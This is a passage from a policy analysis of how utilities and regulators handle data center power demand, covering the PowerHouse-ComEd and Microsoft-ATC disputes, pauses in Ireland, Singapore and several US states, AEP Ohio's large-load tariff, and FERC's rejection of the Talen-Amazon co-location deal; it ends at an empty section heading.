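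FERC accepted the PowerHouse agreement in early 2026 without assessing whether its terms were fair. It relied on the *Mobile-Sierra* presumption, which comes from two 1956 Supreme Court decisions. Under this doctrine, FERC presumes that a contract is just and reasonable if sophisticated parties negotiated it freely at arm's length. In a statement on *Docket No. ER26-1032-000*, Commissioner Judy Chang agreed with the result but questioned how long the presumption could hold. ComEd had asked the Illinois Commerce Commission to make such agreements a condition of retail service, and Chang observed that if the state agreed, future agreements would no longer be purely voluntary. NRG Energy, a power company, argued before the Illinois commission that ComEd could not make retail service depend on FERC's approval of a contract that did not yet exist.

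ComEd then canceled the PowerHouse agreement. By then it had canceled four of the original eight agreements, according to New Project Media's *ComEd cancels half of first TSA cluster, PowerHouse plans to protest*. PowerHouse said ComEd had also canceled a retail service agreement that was pending before the Illinois commission. PowerHouse sued, and on August 14, 2026, it asked FERC to reject the cancellation. It told FERC that the dispute centered on the timing of a security deposit and argued that utilities owned by Exelon, ComEd's parent company, gave different developers different terms. It warned that utilities like ComEd would use their monopoly power "as a bludgeon" until FERC's safeguards against anticompetitive conduct cover large loads as well as power plants.

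The case for ComEd rests on the collateral. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if its customer does not. In February, FERC had accepted a sister agreement that required an irrevocable letter of credit to guarantee the obligations of another developer, Aligned (FERC, 2026). The letter for PowerHouse's $20 billion project was for $1, according to *FERC rejects ComEd's cancellation of PowerHouse Hillwood data center contract* (Howland, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte remarked that this was "less than the price of a cup of coffee". If PowerHouse had walked away, ComEd could have collected only $1 from the bank and would have had to pursue the developer for the rest.

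FERC nevertheless rejected the cancellation on September 22, 2026. Its decision covers the federal agreement, while the retail agreement falls under the Illinois commission, and the campus needs both. PowerHouse also faces a lawsuit from nearby residents seeking to void the city's approval. A developer can therefore win at FERC and still lack power. Because ComEd canceled first, PowerHouse had to spend time and money restoring a contract it had already signed.

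### Microsoft and its utilities in Wisconsin

We Energies, the local utility, is willing to serve Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, but Microsoft objects to the terms. The utility supplies the site over lines that belong to American Transmission Co. (ATC). We Energies and its sister utility together own more than half of ATC. In July 2026, the two companies asked the state commission to approve an agreement that sets a minimum charge for the transmission capacity We Energies had requested for Microsoft.

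The charge would start when the lines go into service, even if Microsoft is not yet using them, and would run for 15 years after ATC completes the last one, according to Urban Milwaukee's *American Transmission Co., We Energies Seek State Approval for Data Center Costs* (2026). If We Energies requested 1,000 MW and Microsoft used only 400 MW, We Energies would still owe ATC for all 1,000 MW and could recover the cost from Microsoft through its special data center rates. Microsoft did not sign the contract but would bear much of its financial risk.

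In August, Microsoft told FERC that ATC and We Energies had negotiated this agreement and four related ones without its input. It objected that the agreements contained errors and contradictions, that large customers could pay twice for the same facilities, and that an early termination fee would give ATC a windfall. It also said nothing in the minimum-charge agreement would stop We Energies from passing the costs on to its other retail customers. Microsoft has publicly pledged to pay for the infrastructure its data centers need. It asked FERC to appoint a settlement judge. ATC and We Energies replied that the agreements would protect other customers and did what FERC had asked for in its June orders. The state commission called the agreements an improvement on past practice but "far from fully responsive", according to Utility Dive.

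*Microsoft challenges ATC plan for data center transmission costs* (Kiefer, 2026) reported that consumer advocates were not satisfied either. Microsoft's complaint about cost shifting is credible partly because those advocates share it, but its objections to double payment and the termination fee are also ordinary bargaining over price. ATC was still seeking FERC's approval when it published its projections for 2027, according to *ATC projects rate decrease with data center charges* (Insight on Business). It planned to bill data centers about $138 million that year through the minimum charge and a second charge for construction still under way. ATC said that without these charges, it would collect about 16.5% more from utilities.

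### Refusals that held in Ireland and Singapore

Ireland effectively stopped new data center connections in Dublin without declaring a formal moratorium. In November 2021, its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), required network companies to consider whether a proposed data center was in a part of the grid short of capacity, whether it would bring its own generation or storage, and whether it could cut its demand on request. Dublin was short of capacity, and in early 2022 EirGrid, the national grid operator, indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centers there before 2028. EU law requires network operators to treat customers without discrimination but lets them refuse for lack of capacity if they give substantiated reasons.

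Developers still built and filled sites that already had connection agreements, which the policy left in place. Data centers used 14% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 and 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Some developers without a grid offer turned to the gas network to fuel their own generators.

In December 2025, four years after the original direction, the CRU set new conditions that moved Ireland from refusing data centers to requiring developers to bring much of their own supply. A new data center must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the demand it requests, and that equipment must take part in the wholesale electricity market. The data center must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable power generated in Ireland, though it has several years to reach that share. For a 500 MW campus running at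 full load, that is about 3.5 TWh a year.

Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019. It owns most of the land, which gave it unusual control, and it worried about the power use and carbon emissions of an industry that used about 7% of the country's electricity. It lifted the pause in January 2022 but invited companies to compete for a small amount of capacity. In July 2023, it awarded about 80 MW to four applicants: Microsoft, Equinix, GDS, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance. It judged proposals partly on their energy efficiency and expected contribution to the economy. An American utility that chose customers by their value to the economy would have trouble defending the choice under its duty to serve.

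### State pauses in the United States

New York enacted the first statewide pause on building large data centers. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which directs the Department of Environmental Conservation to stop issuing certain permits for data centers that use 50 MW or more. The order is in effect while the Department of Public Service, which also regulates utilities, prepares an environmental impact statement on such sites, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. The environmental department enforces the pause and utilities keep their duty to serve, so a developer with a grid connection could still be unable to build.

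Projects that already have all their permits can go ahead despite New York's moratorium on new large data centers, Quartz (2026) reported. The governor's office said the pause would last up to a year, but the order does not set that limit, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The legislature passed a bill in June that goes further than the order, according to 6sqft's *New York imposes nation’s first one-year ban on new large data centers* (2026).

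New York had little existing business to lose because it had almost no large data centers (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). But data centers accounted for nearly 12 GW of requests in the state grid operator's queue in May 2026, and more than 8 GW of that had arrived in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. If those requests resemble the ones in Texas, many would have failed anyway.

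Texas has paused data center grid connections, and ERCOT is withholding approvals until it finishes the governor's audit. Governor Abbott wrote that any project failing the state's requirements "must be denied connection", according to EC&M's *Governor Abbott Orders Comprehensive Review of Data Centers Connecting to Texas Grid*. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* objected that nobody had published a passing standard, so developers of similar projects could get opposite answers without knowing why. The audit also asks about noise and outdoor lighting, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). A refusal on those grounds would be hard to reconcile with a Texas utility's duty to serve every consumer in its area, and a developer would have good reason to challenge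 it.

Maine nearly acted before either of them. Its legislature voted to pause data centers of more than 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, 2026. Mills supported a temporary pause but wanted an exemption for a project already under way at a former paper mill, according to Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. By June, 14 states had considered a moratorium, and by August at least 81 cities and counties had one.

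### Where the refused projects went

Most projects that governments have paused in the United States are still waiting, because the pauses are only months old. The developers of the 17 Texas sites that lack only final approval to energize have little reason to move, since they have already spent years securing a connection and would have to start again elsewhere. A developer with only an option on land can leave easily. The ComEd cancellations are hard to trace because a developer that loses its contract can keep the land and apply again, sell it, or quietly give up.

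Singapore is the clearest case of relocation. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021 and several hundred megawatts running by 2025. Cheaper land and power would have attracted some of them without Singapore's pause, but Johor is close enough to serve Singapore's customers, so the restrictions probably moved much of the construction there. By late 2024, Johor's authorities were also rejecting some applications.

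Refusing to sell land can stop a data center just as refusing to supply power can. In 2022, Meta dropped a very large data center planned for Zeewolde in the Netherlands after the Dutch Senate opposed the sale of state land for it.

In the United States, moving may become harder as neighboring states add their own restrictions. A developer leaving New York for Pennsylvania would face an executive order on data centers of more than 25 MW, which Governor Josh Shapiro issued on August 18, 2026, five weeks after New York's pause began. Data centers that agree to the state's standards, including new power supplies in the same part of the grid, get a faster environmental review. The state will not consider applications from the others until they have every local permit.

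## Large-load tariffs: paying for capacity whether or not it is used

A utility that has to serve a data center can still charge it for most of the capacity it requested, even if it uses less. If the 500 MW campus opens at only 200 MW and pays in proportion, it covers $19 million of a new power plant's $47.5 million first-year cost and leaves $28.5 million to others. If the utility bills it for at least 85% of the 500 MW, it pays about $40.4 million and leaves about $7.1 million.

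Ordinary rates for big customers offer little protection of this kind. Data centers in Northern Virginia have paid Dominion's GS-4 rate for more than a decade, and it requires only a one-year contract, according to *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026), a study from the consulting firm E3. Short contracts are tolerable for factories, because when one closes, growth elsewhere soon absorbs the few megawatts it frees. But a utility that loses a 500 MW campus needs another campus to replace it, and if demand for AI falls, the likely candidates will be cutting back too. So utilities have written separate tariffs for their largest customers, with longer contracts and a minimum bill.

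### The terms of AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio delivers power to 1.5 million customers and belongs to American Electric Power (AEP), which operates in 11 states. Its special tariff for data centers took effect on July 23, 2025. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the terms apply to new data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more. The utility adds up the demand of all the facilities on a site, so an owner cannot avoid the terms by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

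The developer first pays for a load study, which costs $10,000 for a site below 50 MW, $50,000 up to 100 MW and $100,000 above that. It must also own, lease or hold an option on the land. After receiving a service plan, it has 60 days to sign two contracts. Under the first, which covers construction, the developer repays everything AEP Ohio has spent on the connection if it cancels or delays by more than 12 months. The second, the electric service agreement, covers the years after the power is ready.

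The service agreement lets the site's demand grow in steps over a *ramp period* of up to four years. The developer must reserve at least 50% of its final capacity in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth. The contract then runs for eight more years, for a maximum initial term of 12 years. AEP Ohio gives only a good-faith estimate of when service will start. If the equipment is late, the developer can ask the state commission to adjust the contract's length, but the tariff does not guarantee a change.

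Large customers pay for the energy they use and also pay a demand charge based on their highest power draw in the month. The *minimum demand charge* sets a floor under the demand charge. Each month AEP Ohio bills for at least 85% of the customer's highest demand in the past 11 months or a share of its contracted capacity, whichever is greater. That share is 60% for a 25 MW site, about 77% at 75 MW, and reaches its maximum of 85% at roughly 117 MW. The comparable figure under the old tariff was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys' summary, *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio’s Data Center*.

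A utility may be unable to collect the minimum bill from a bankrupt customer, so the tariff also requires collateral equal to half the minimum charges over the contract. A customer is exempt if it has credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash of more than ten times the collateral. A developer without such ratings can rely on a richer sponsor that signs the contract with it.

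A customer can leave early only after its fifth year at full capacity, and it must pay an *exit fee* of 36 months of minimum charges. Three years of the contract remain at that point, so leaving costs as much as staying and paying the minimum. A customer that shrinks its plans can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to 25% of its capacity to another data center, which must post its own collateral. Both companies must confirm in writing that no money changed hands beyond the cost of the transfer, which makes it harder to reserve grid capacity and sell it at a profit.

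### A 500 MW contract in dollars

Applying AEP Ohio's terms to the published price in Dominion's new GS-5 rate shows the scale of the commitment. GS-5 takes effect on January 1, 2027, for Virginia customers of at least 25 MW on lines of 69 kilovolts or more, and requires a 14-year contract with a four-year ramp. Feng and colleagues put its demand charge at $244 per kilowatt a year, compared with $140 under GS-4. The result is not a quotation for a site in Ohio because AEP Ohio's own charges differ, partly because Dominion sells generation along with delivery, while AEP Ohio's customers can buy their energy from other suppliers.

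At full use, a 500 MW campus would pay $122 million a year in demand charges. If it used only 200 MW, demand charges based on actual use would be $48.8 million. With an 85% minimum, the utility would bill it for 425 MW, or $103.7 million. The campus also pays about $48.50 for each megawatt-hour it uses. Its average cost per megawatt-hour would therefore rise from about $76 at full use to $108 at 200 MW, because the demand charge is spread over less energy.

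The minimum applies to smaller amounts during the ramp. Over the whole 12 years, the campus would owe about $1.13 billion in minimum charges even if it used no power. The collateral is half of that, $563 million. To avoid posting it, a company would need more than $5.6 billion in cash as well as the credit ratings. The largest technology companies can meet that test, while a property company that has secured land but no tenant almost certainly cannot. The exit fee would be $311 million.

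The collateral covers half of what the customer owes. If the customer went bankrupt in the campus's first year, the utility could collect up to $563 million from the guarantee and would have to seek the rest in bankruptcy court. By comparison, ComEd held a letter of credit for $1 from PowerHouse.

### How common these terms have become

State regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years, according to Lindemann and Haynes's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026). On March 31, 2026, their organizations' public database listed 77 tariffs and service rules from 60 utilities in 36 states. Regulators had approved 51 and had yet to decide on the other 26. In November 2025, the database had listed 65 entries from 33 states, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and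 Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026). Recent filings are so similar that the bank CoBank describes a standard "archetype" in *The state of large load rate design*.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, examined 55 tariffs for the 2026 update of their survey. They identified 18 elements and sorted them by how common they were and whether utilities were using them more, Utility Dive reported. Eight are established and have appeared in more than two thirds of tariffs since before 2025, among them minimum contract lengths, minimum bills and collateral. Five are spreading:

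- studies that the customer pays for in advance;
- deadlines for ramping up to full demand;
- exit fees;
- conditions for changing the size of a contract;
- "hold harmless" clauses, which make the customer cover any gap between what it pays and what it costs to serve.

Four more tariff elements are about as common as they were 18 months earlier. One is a price premium, which at least covers the cost of service and in some tariffs also subsidizes other customers. Only clauses that restrict the tariff to a particular type of customer are becoming less common. AEP Ohio's tariff, for example, applies only to data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, so a 500 MW aluminum smelter would not have to sign it.

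The average minimum contract term rose from five years in tariffs proposed before 2025 to 12 years in later ones. The American Public Power Association reports the same two figures as medians. Terms still range from five years at Entergy Louisiana to the 20 years that El Paso Electric has proposed. Size thresholds in the 55 tariffs run from 0.3 MW to 150 MW. Lindemann and Haynes found that nearly all tariffs approved before 2025 used a threshold of 25 MW or less, while about two thirds of those approved in 2025 used one between 50 and 150 MW. A threshold of 50 MW or more exempts ordinary factories from the terms, but it also exempts a 40 MW data center.

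Pennsylvania's utility commission proposed a model for the whole state in November 2025, with a much shorter contract than AEP Ohio's or Dominion's.

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion GS-5 | Pennsylvania model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 25 MW | 25 MW | 50 MW, or 100 MW in aggregate |
| Minimum contract | Ramp plus 8 years | 14 years | 5 years |
| Ramp period | Up to 4 years | 4 years | 3 to 5 years |
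| Minimum bill | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | Depends on contracted capacity | 80% of contracted capacity |

The Pennsylvania model would also make each large customer pay into its utility's hardship fund every year, based on its peak demand. Because that payment does not cover any cost of serving the data center, it shows that a commission can use a tariff to attach other conditions to electricity, at least when they concern other people's bills.

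### Electricity's share of the cost of a data center

At $69 per megawatt-hour, a campus that draws 1 GW around the clock would pay about $0.6 billion a year. That price is between Dominion's two rates for a customer with constant demand, about $63 under GS-4 and $76 under GS-5. At the other rates Feng and colleagues compared, the campus would pay about $0.71 billion to Oncor in Texas, $0.73 billion to ComEd and $0.83 billion to Georgia Power. They modeled a 25 MW site, and Georgia Power's rate falls as a customer uses more, so a 1 GW campus there would probably pay less.

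The campus costs far more than its electricity. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that a 1 GW AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At the lower total, if the $35 billion of equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 20, the campus costs about $7.75 billion a year before financing and staff. Electricity adds roughly 7% to that, so doubling its price would raise the yearly cost by about another 7%.

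Commissions base rates on the utility's costs, so rates are unlikely to double. Dominion's move from GS-4 to GS-5 raises the demand charge by almost three quarters, but it would add only about $113 million a year to the bill of a 1 GW campus, or little more than 1% of the campus's yearly cost. A company that expects to make money from its chips will rarely cancel over that amount, and most would rather pay extra to get power earlier.

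Price probably affects where a company builds more than how much it builds. The cheapest and most expensive of the five rates differ by about $270 million a year for 1 GW, which could determine the choice between two otherwise equal sites. For most of the industry's largest companies, then, a tariff shifts the cost of unused power lines from households to shareholders without much changing how many data centers they build.

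The tariff has a much stronger effect on a developer that has not yet raised its capital. Minimum charges of $1.13 billion over 12 years are less than 5% of the $25 billion a fully equipped 500 MW campus would cost. But under the same contract, a developer with an option on farmland and no tenant must find $563 million of collateral before it has any income.

### AEP Ohio's moratorium and the order that ended it

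AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023 without first asking the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio for approval. According to Vorys, the utility said its engineers needed time to study the effect of an expected 30,000 MW of new demand. The peak demand of all its customers had been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years.

In May 2024, AEP Ohio asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a special data center tariff, and the parties split into two groups that each proposed a settlement. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the Data Center Coalition and an energy group representing Ohio's manufacturers signed one in October. Two weeks later, AEP Ohio signed the other with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and others (PUCO, 2025). The technology companies had wanted shorter contracts and a more flexible ramp-up of their demand.

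The commission adopted AEP Ohio's settlement on July 9, 2025, with a small change to the collateral rules, and ordered the utility to lift the moratorium as soon as possible. It rejected the argument that the tariff unjustly singled out data centers, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*. By then the moratorium had kept developers from signing contracts for power in central Ohio for 28 months, which gave them a strong reason to accept whatever terms came with the reopening.

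The tariff gave developers already waiting in the queue 45 days to request a study and pay for it. AEP Ohio reported the results to the commission on February 12, 2026, and New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* details them. Interest had exceeded 30,000 MW before the tariff, but developers requested studies for only 13,022.7 MW, at 36 sites. They signed contracts for 5,642 MW, of which 4,842 MW is in central Ohio, and AEP Ohio expects those projects to start taking power by 2030. Zach Miller, who runs data center connections at the utility, said the new rules separated real projects from "tire kickers" (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*).

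Those 5,642 MW are less than a third of the 17,861 MW that AEP Ohio has agreed to supply to data centers. It contracted for the other 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, and those customers are exempt from the new terms. The stricter minimums therefore do not protect households if demand from this larger group falls. The companies that signed early were probably also the best prepared, and if so, the 30 GW of inquiries contained an unusually high share of weak projects from the start.

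The commission has kept adding protections. In April 2026, it approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers, according to WVXU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). In August, it addressed a gap in Ohio's competitive market, where customers choose their own energy supplier but can fall back on default service from the utility. If a 500 MW campus did so when market prices rose, AEP Ohio would have to buy a great deal of expensive power, and everyone on the default rate would share the cost. A data center must now give 180 days' notice before returning, and AEP Ohio will buy its energy separately and charge it the full cost, as The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026) reported. The commission's chair, Jenifer French, linked the order to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House effort to keep data center costs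 off other customers' bills.

### Whether the tariff turned away real projects

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association thinks AEP Ohio inflated its starting figure of 30,000 MW. The association's president, Ryan Augsburger, said the utility had used the figure in the media but that it was "never used as a load forecast for planning" (Evans, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*). If so, the drop to 5,642 MW is no achievement, because the missing demand never existed. The association also says AEP has not changed the demand forecast it gives PJM, which affects what everyone pays for capacity. AEP Ohio wrote in its February letter that the reduced figure would now go into PJM's transmission planning. Both statements may be true, since AEP could have left the speculative projects out of its forecasts all along.

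Manufacturers fear that a utility allowed to single out data centers could single out steel mills next, and in November 2025 they appealed the commission's decision to the Ohio Supreme Court. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025) calls the decision unfair discrimination against customers that use a lot of power. AEP Ohio replied that the tariff makes data centers pay their fair share of upgrades and avoids stranded investment, meaning equipment that no customer is left to pay for, according to Mahoning Matters. The association also complained that nobody had analyzed whether data centers were shifting costs to others. Its *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) points out that the minimum charges increase AEP's revenue. That is correct, but a minimum charge can also protect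 households.

The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, makes the opposite complaint, that the tariff drives away real investment. Prabhakar's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (March 2026) bases its argument on Ramsey pricing, the principle that a utility recovering fixed costs does the least economic damage by charging the most to customers whose behavior changes least when prices rise. Households cannot move to avoid a higher bill, while data centers can choose another state or generate their own power. On this view, AEP Ohio has put its heaviest charges on the customers most likely to leave, and households will pay for a grid with fewer users.

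The argument depends on data centers being sensitive to electricity prices. If electricity is about 7% of a campus's yearly cost, they are probably not very sensitive, and Ramsey pricing would support charging them more. Prabhakar's comparison with Indiana also weakens the argument. Indiana Michigan Power, another AEP company, has an 80% minimum, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed settlements there. For a 500 MW contract, the difference between 80% and 85% is 25 MW, or about $6 million a year at Dominion's rate, and the customer pays it only if it uses less than it reserved. Companies that accept 80% are unlikely to leave Ohio over another five percentage points. The longer commitment might matter more to them, since it can outlast two generations of chips.

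About 17,000 MW dropped out at the first of the two steps, when a developer had only to show that it controlled a site and pay at most $100,000. Those requirements would not have deterred a company planning to spend billions. Some developers may have left because they had already read the contract terms, but most of this capacity was probably speculative or duplicated elsewhere.

The second step is harder to judge. Developers of about 7,380 MW controlled their land and paid for a study, then declined to sign after seeing the contract. AEP Ohio has not published their reasons. This is the group in which the tariff could have stopped real projects. Some developers may have been unable to find the collateral, in which case the tariff worked as AEP Ohio intended, although a developer can be short of collateral and still have a good site. Others may have disliked the estimated date for power in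 AEP Ohio's offer. A developer that needed power in 2027 might have declined an offer of power in 2030 even on the old terms.

Demand in the rest of AEP's territory has not visibly fallen. AEP (2026) reports that the company signed 15 GW of new commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and expects 84 GW of contracted new demand by 2031 across its 11 states. The forecast includes only projects with signed agreements, and AEP describes its service contracts as *take-or-pay*, meaning that the customer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the power. However, AEP has an interest in a large forecast because it earns more when it builds more, and a signed contract does not guarantee a finished data center.

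Most of the quarter's growth came from one project in Ohio, a 10.4 GW campus that the SoftBank-backed developer SB Energy plans at a former uranium enrichment plant in Piketon (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). The campus would need about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's existing customers use at their peak. SB Energy accepted a 20-year service agreement, eight years longer than the tariff's longest initial term. The agreement shows that strict terms have not kept the biggest projects out of the state, but it does not prove that smaller developers can accept those terms, because Piketon has advantages that an ordinary site lacks, including the support of the US Department of Energy.

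The campus also needs three new transmission lines. AEP Ohio (2026) estimated their cost at $4.2 billion when it announced the plan in March, and the estimate had risen to about $5 billion by the autumn. AEP plans to start construction in early 2027 and finish the lines between late 2028 and 2030. SB Energy will repay the cost over the two decades after the lines enter service, according to BIC Magazine's *AEP selects Jacobs and WSP to lead $37B transmission grid expansion*. Until around 2050, other customers' protection from that cost will depend on SB Energy's ability to pay and, if it cannot, on any security AEP holds.

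## Data centers beside power plants: Talen, Amazon and the rules that followed

A developer can try to avoid the connection study, the refusal and the tariff by building a data center next to an operating power plant and taking electricity directly from it. The industry calls this *co-location*. The power is *behind the meter*, meaning it reaches the data center without passing through the meter that records what the plant delivers to the grid. Talen Energy, an independent power company, and Amazon tried this at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. FERC blocked their expansion in November 2024, and a year later it ordered PJM to write rules for all such projects.

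### What the developer gains and what the grid still supplies

An existing plant saves time because it already has land, fuel and transmission lines sized for its output. A campus that draws all its power from the plant next door needs no new lines and pays no transmission or distribution charges, and the plant's owner gets a fixed price for years instead of the changing wholesale price. But PJM's independent market monitor said the core benefit to the data center was avoiding state and federal regulation and the charges that come with it, according to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024).

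Engineers disagree about whether such a campus leaves the grid. Exelon and AEP, which own utilities across PJM, pointed out that a nuclear plant cannot run without outside electricity. A data center's demand also rises and falls while reactors typically run at a constant output, so other plants have to make up the difference. The grid also provides spare generators, steady voltage and the ability to restart plants after a blackout, and Exelon and AEP argued that the campus would benefit from these services without paying for them.

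Constellation, which could make similar deals for its own nuclear plants, replied that a relay can switch the campus off as soon as its generator fails. Constellation said that any service the grid provides goes to the generator, and that FERC has chosen not to charge generators for such services. PJM told Maryland regulators in September 2024 that co-located load benefits from the grid "under any configuration", because the load stays synchronized with the grid.

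The dispute matters most when a reactor shuts down suddenly. Suppose one of Susquehanna's two 1,260 MW reactors sends 480 MW to the campus and 780 MW to the grid. If the reactor trips and the campus disconnects at once, the grid has to replace 780 MW. If the campus keeps running on grid power, or on the second reactor's output, which the grid was counting on, the grid has to replace 1,260 MW, the same as if the campus were an ordinary customer. Co-location therefore reduces the power the grid must replace only if the campus disconnects or switches to its own backup generators when its reactor trips.

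### The request for 480 MW

Susquehanna can produce 2,520 MW. In March 2023, FERC's staff, without a vote by the commissioners, accepted an agreement that let the plant supply up to 150 MW of data center load behind each reactor, or 300 MW in all. The agreement required equipment to keep the campus from drawing power from the lines of PPL Electric Utilities, the local utility, and to disconnect the campus if on-site generation failed. The plant also had to give up its right to sell the same megawatts to the grid as capacity.

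Talen announced in March 2024 that it had sold the campus to Amazon for $650 million. Utility Dive reported that Amazon agreed to buy power in steps of 120 MW and that the campus could grow to 960 MW.

In June 2024, PJM asked FERC to raise the limit from 300 MW to 480 MW. PJM's studies had found that the plant could divert 480 MW without a material effect on the network. Beyond that, PJM could not be sure of delivering power from generators to where it was needed unless somebody paid for upgrades. Susquehanna had designed equipment to carry the full 960 MW but would have to wait to use all of it until those problems were solved.

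The amended agreement also added safeguards. If one reactor failed, the other could supply the campus only with PJM's permission, and Susquehanna could not install equipment that would make the switch automatically. Susquehanna would also need to buy replacement capacity for the region before it supplied additional load.

PJM could not simply sign these terms, because FERC requires a standard contract for connecting power plants. FERC introduced the requirement in 2003 for plants larger than 20 MW, partly because a utility that could write different terms for each plant could favor its own. FERC allows exceptions in a small number of cases with specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues or other unique factors. The grid operator then faces what FERC calls a "high burden": it must show that each change is necessary, even if the new term is as good as the standard one or better.

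The clause that mattered most to the other utilities said that the campus was not *network load*, the demand a utility designates for full service from the transmission system. PJM must plan the grid to serve network load, and the utility pays according to how much that load draws at the zone's annual peak. The alternative is point-to-point service, in which a customer reserves capacity between two places on the grid. Exelon and AEP said PJM's tariff allows only these two services, and that FERC had refused in 2020 to create another category for the railroad Amtrak. PJM answered that the clause only stated a fact, since no utility had designated the campus as its load. In practice, the campus would have paid for neither service.

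### The $140 million claim and the 2023 outage

Exelon and AEP told FERC that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in costs onto other customers. Their witnesses calculated this by applying one of PPL's retail rates, including transmission, distribution, PJM's services and taxes, to a 480 MW campus running at 98% of full load. Such a campus would use about 4.12 TWh a year, so $140 million works out to roughly $34 per megawatt-hour.

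Susquehanna replied that the $140 million was what PPL would have billed, and that no one had incurred that cost. PPL had built nothing to serve the campus, so it had no unpaid investment to recover from households. PPL, which would have collected the money, also called the estimate too high. Exelon and AEP answered that nobody had found an error in their calculation or offered a different estimate.

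If Amazon would otherwise have built in another state, PPL's other customers lose nothing when the campus avoids the charges, but if it would have taken an ordinary connection from PPL, they lose a large contribution to the cost of lines they already pay for. Amazon agreed to an ordinary connection seven months after the ruling, so Exelon and AEP were probably right on this point. Their figure still overstates the harm, because part of it is taxes and part would pay for services that PPL would have to provide. Constellation also pointed out that connecting a data center to the grid often requires upgrades, and that other customers pay most of the cost.

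An incident at the site suggested that the campus might draw power from the grid. In November 2023, before Amazon bought the campus, one of the reactors had an unplanned outage. The co-located facility should have drawn power from the other reactor but took it from the grid for several hours. The agreement in force at the time required equipment to prevent this. Susquehanna said the draw was inadvertent and that it had paid the local transmission owner for the service. It then installed more equipment, so that a failure would send duplicate signals to a breaker that cuts the campus off. The incident made the promise of complete separation harder to accept without rules for what happens when separation fails, though it does not prove that the new equipment would fail.

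### What FERC decided, and what it left open

FERC rejected the amended agreement on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one. Commissioners Mark Christie and Lindsay See formed the majority, Chairman Willie Phillips dissented, and the other two commissioners did not take part.

PJM had argued that Susquehanna's arrangement was the first of its kind. The majority noted that many of the special terms closely followed PJM's general guidance for co-located data centers, which PJM had written after almost two years of talks among its members failed to produce formal rules. Other companies wanted the same arrangement. The majority reasoned that terms PJM might offer to any plant could hardly be necessary because of something unique to this one, so PJM had not met its burden.

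FERC did not decide whether a co-located campus uses the transmission system, whether the campus must pay for that system, or whether the $140 million estimate was right. It also took no position on PJM's guidance document. Christie wrote separately that the rejection was without prejudice and that the arrangement might prove acceptable on a better record. He also warned that approval would have set a precedent for similar deals.

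Because FERC rejected only the amendment, the earlier agreement remained in force and the campus kept its 300 MW. Phillips objected that the majority had rejected protections that PPL wanted. PPL had told FERC that under the existing terms, a reactor failure could shift the campus's demand onto PPL's lines without warning. Phillips would have accepted the amendment and required PJM to file regular reports on how it worked.

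Phillips also argued that the decision endangered national security, because American leadership in AI depends on data centers and data centers depend on reliable electricity. The majority replied that the dissent did not detail how the order would cause that harm. No commissioner treated the purpose of the computing as a reason to withhold power. Phillips, the only one to discuss AI at any length, wanted to connect the campus sooner.

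Investors had expected approval. On the next trading day, Constellation's shares fell 12.6%, Talen's 8% and those of Vistra, another nuclear plant owner, 6.3%. Investors apparently thought selling power directly to data centers was worth considerably more than selling it through the grid.

In January 2025, Talen asked the Fifth Circuit to review the decision. On April 10, FERC again ruled against the agreement by 2 to 1, for largely the same reasons, according to Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again* (2025). Talen said it would continue its appeal. Two months later, it signed a new contract that did not depend on winning the appeal. Talen's annual report for 2025 describes the legal and regulatory matters surrounding the Amazon contract as resolved.

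### The new contract

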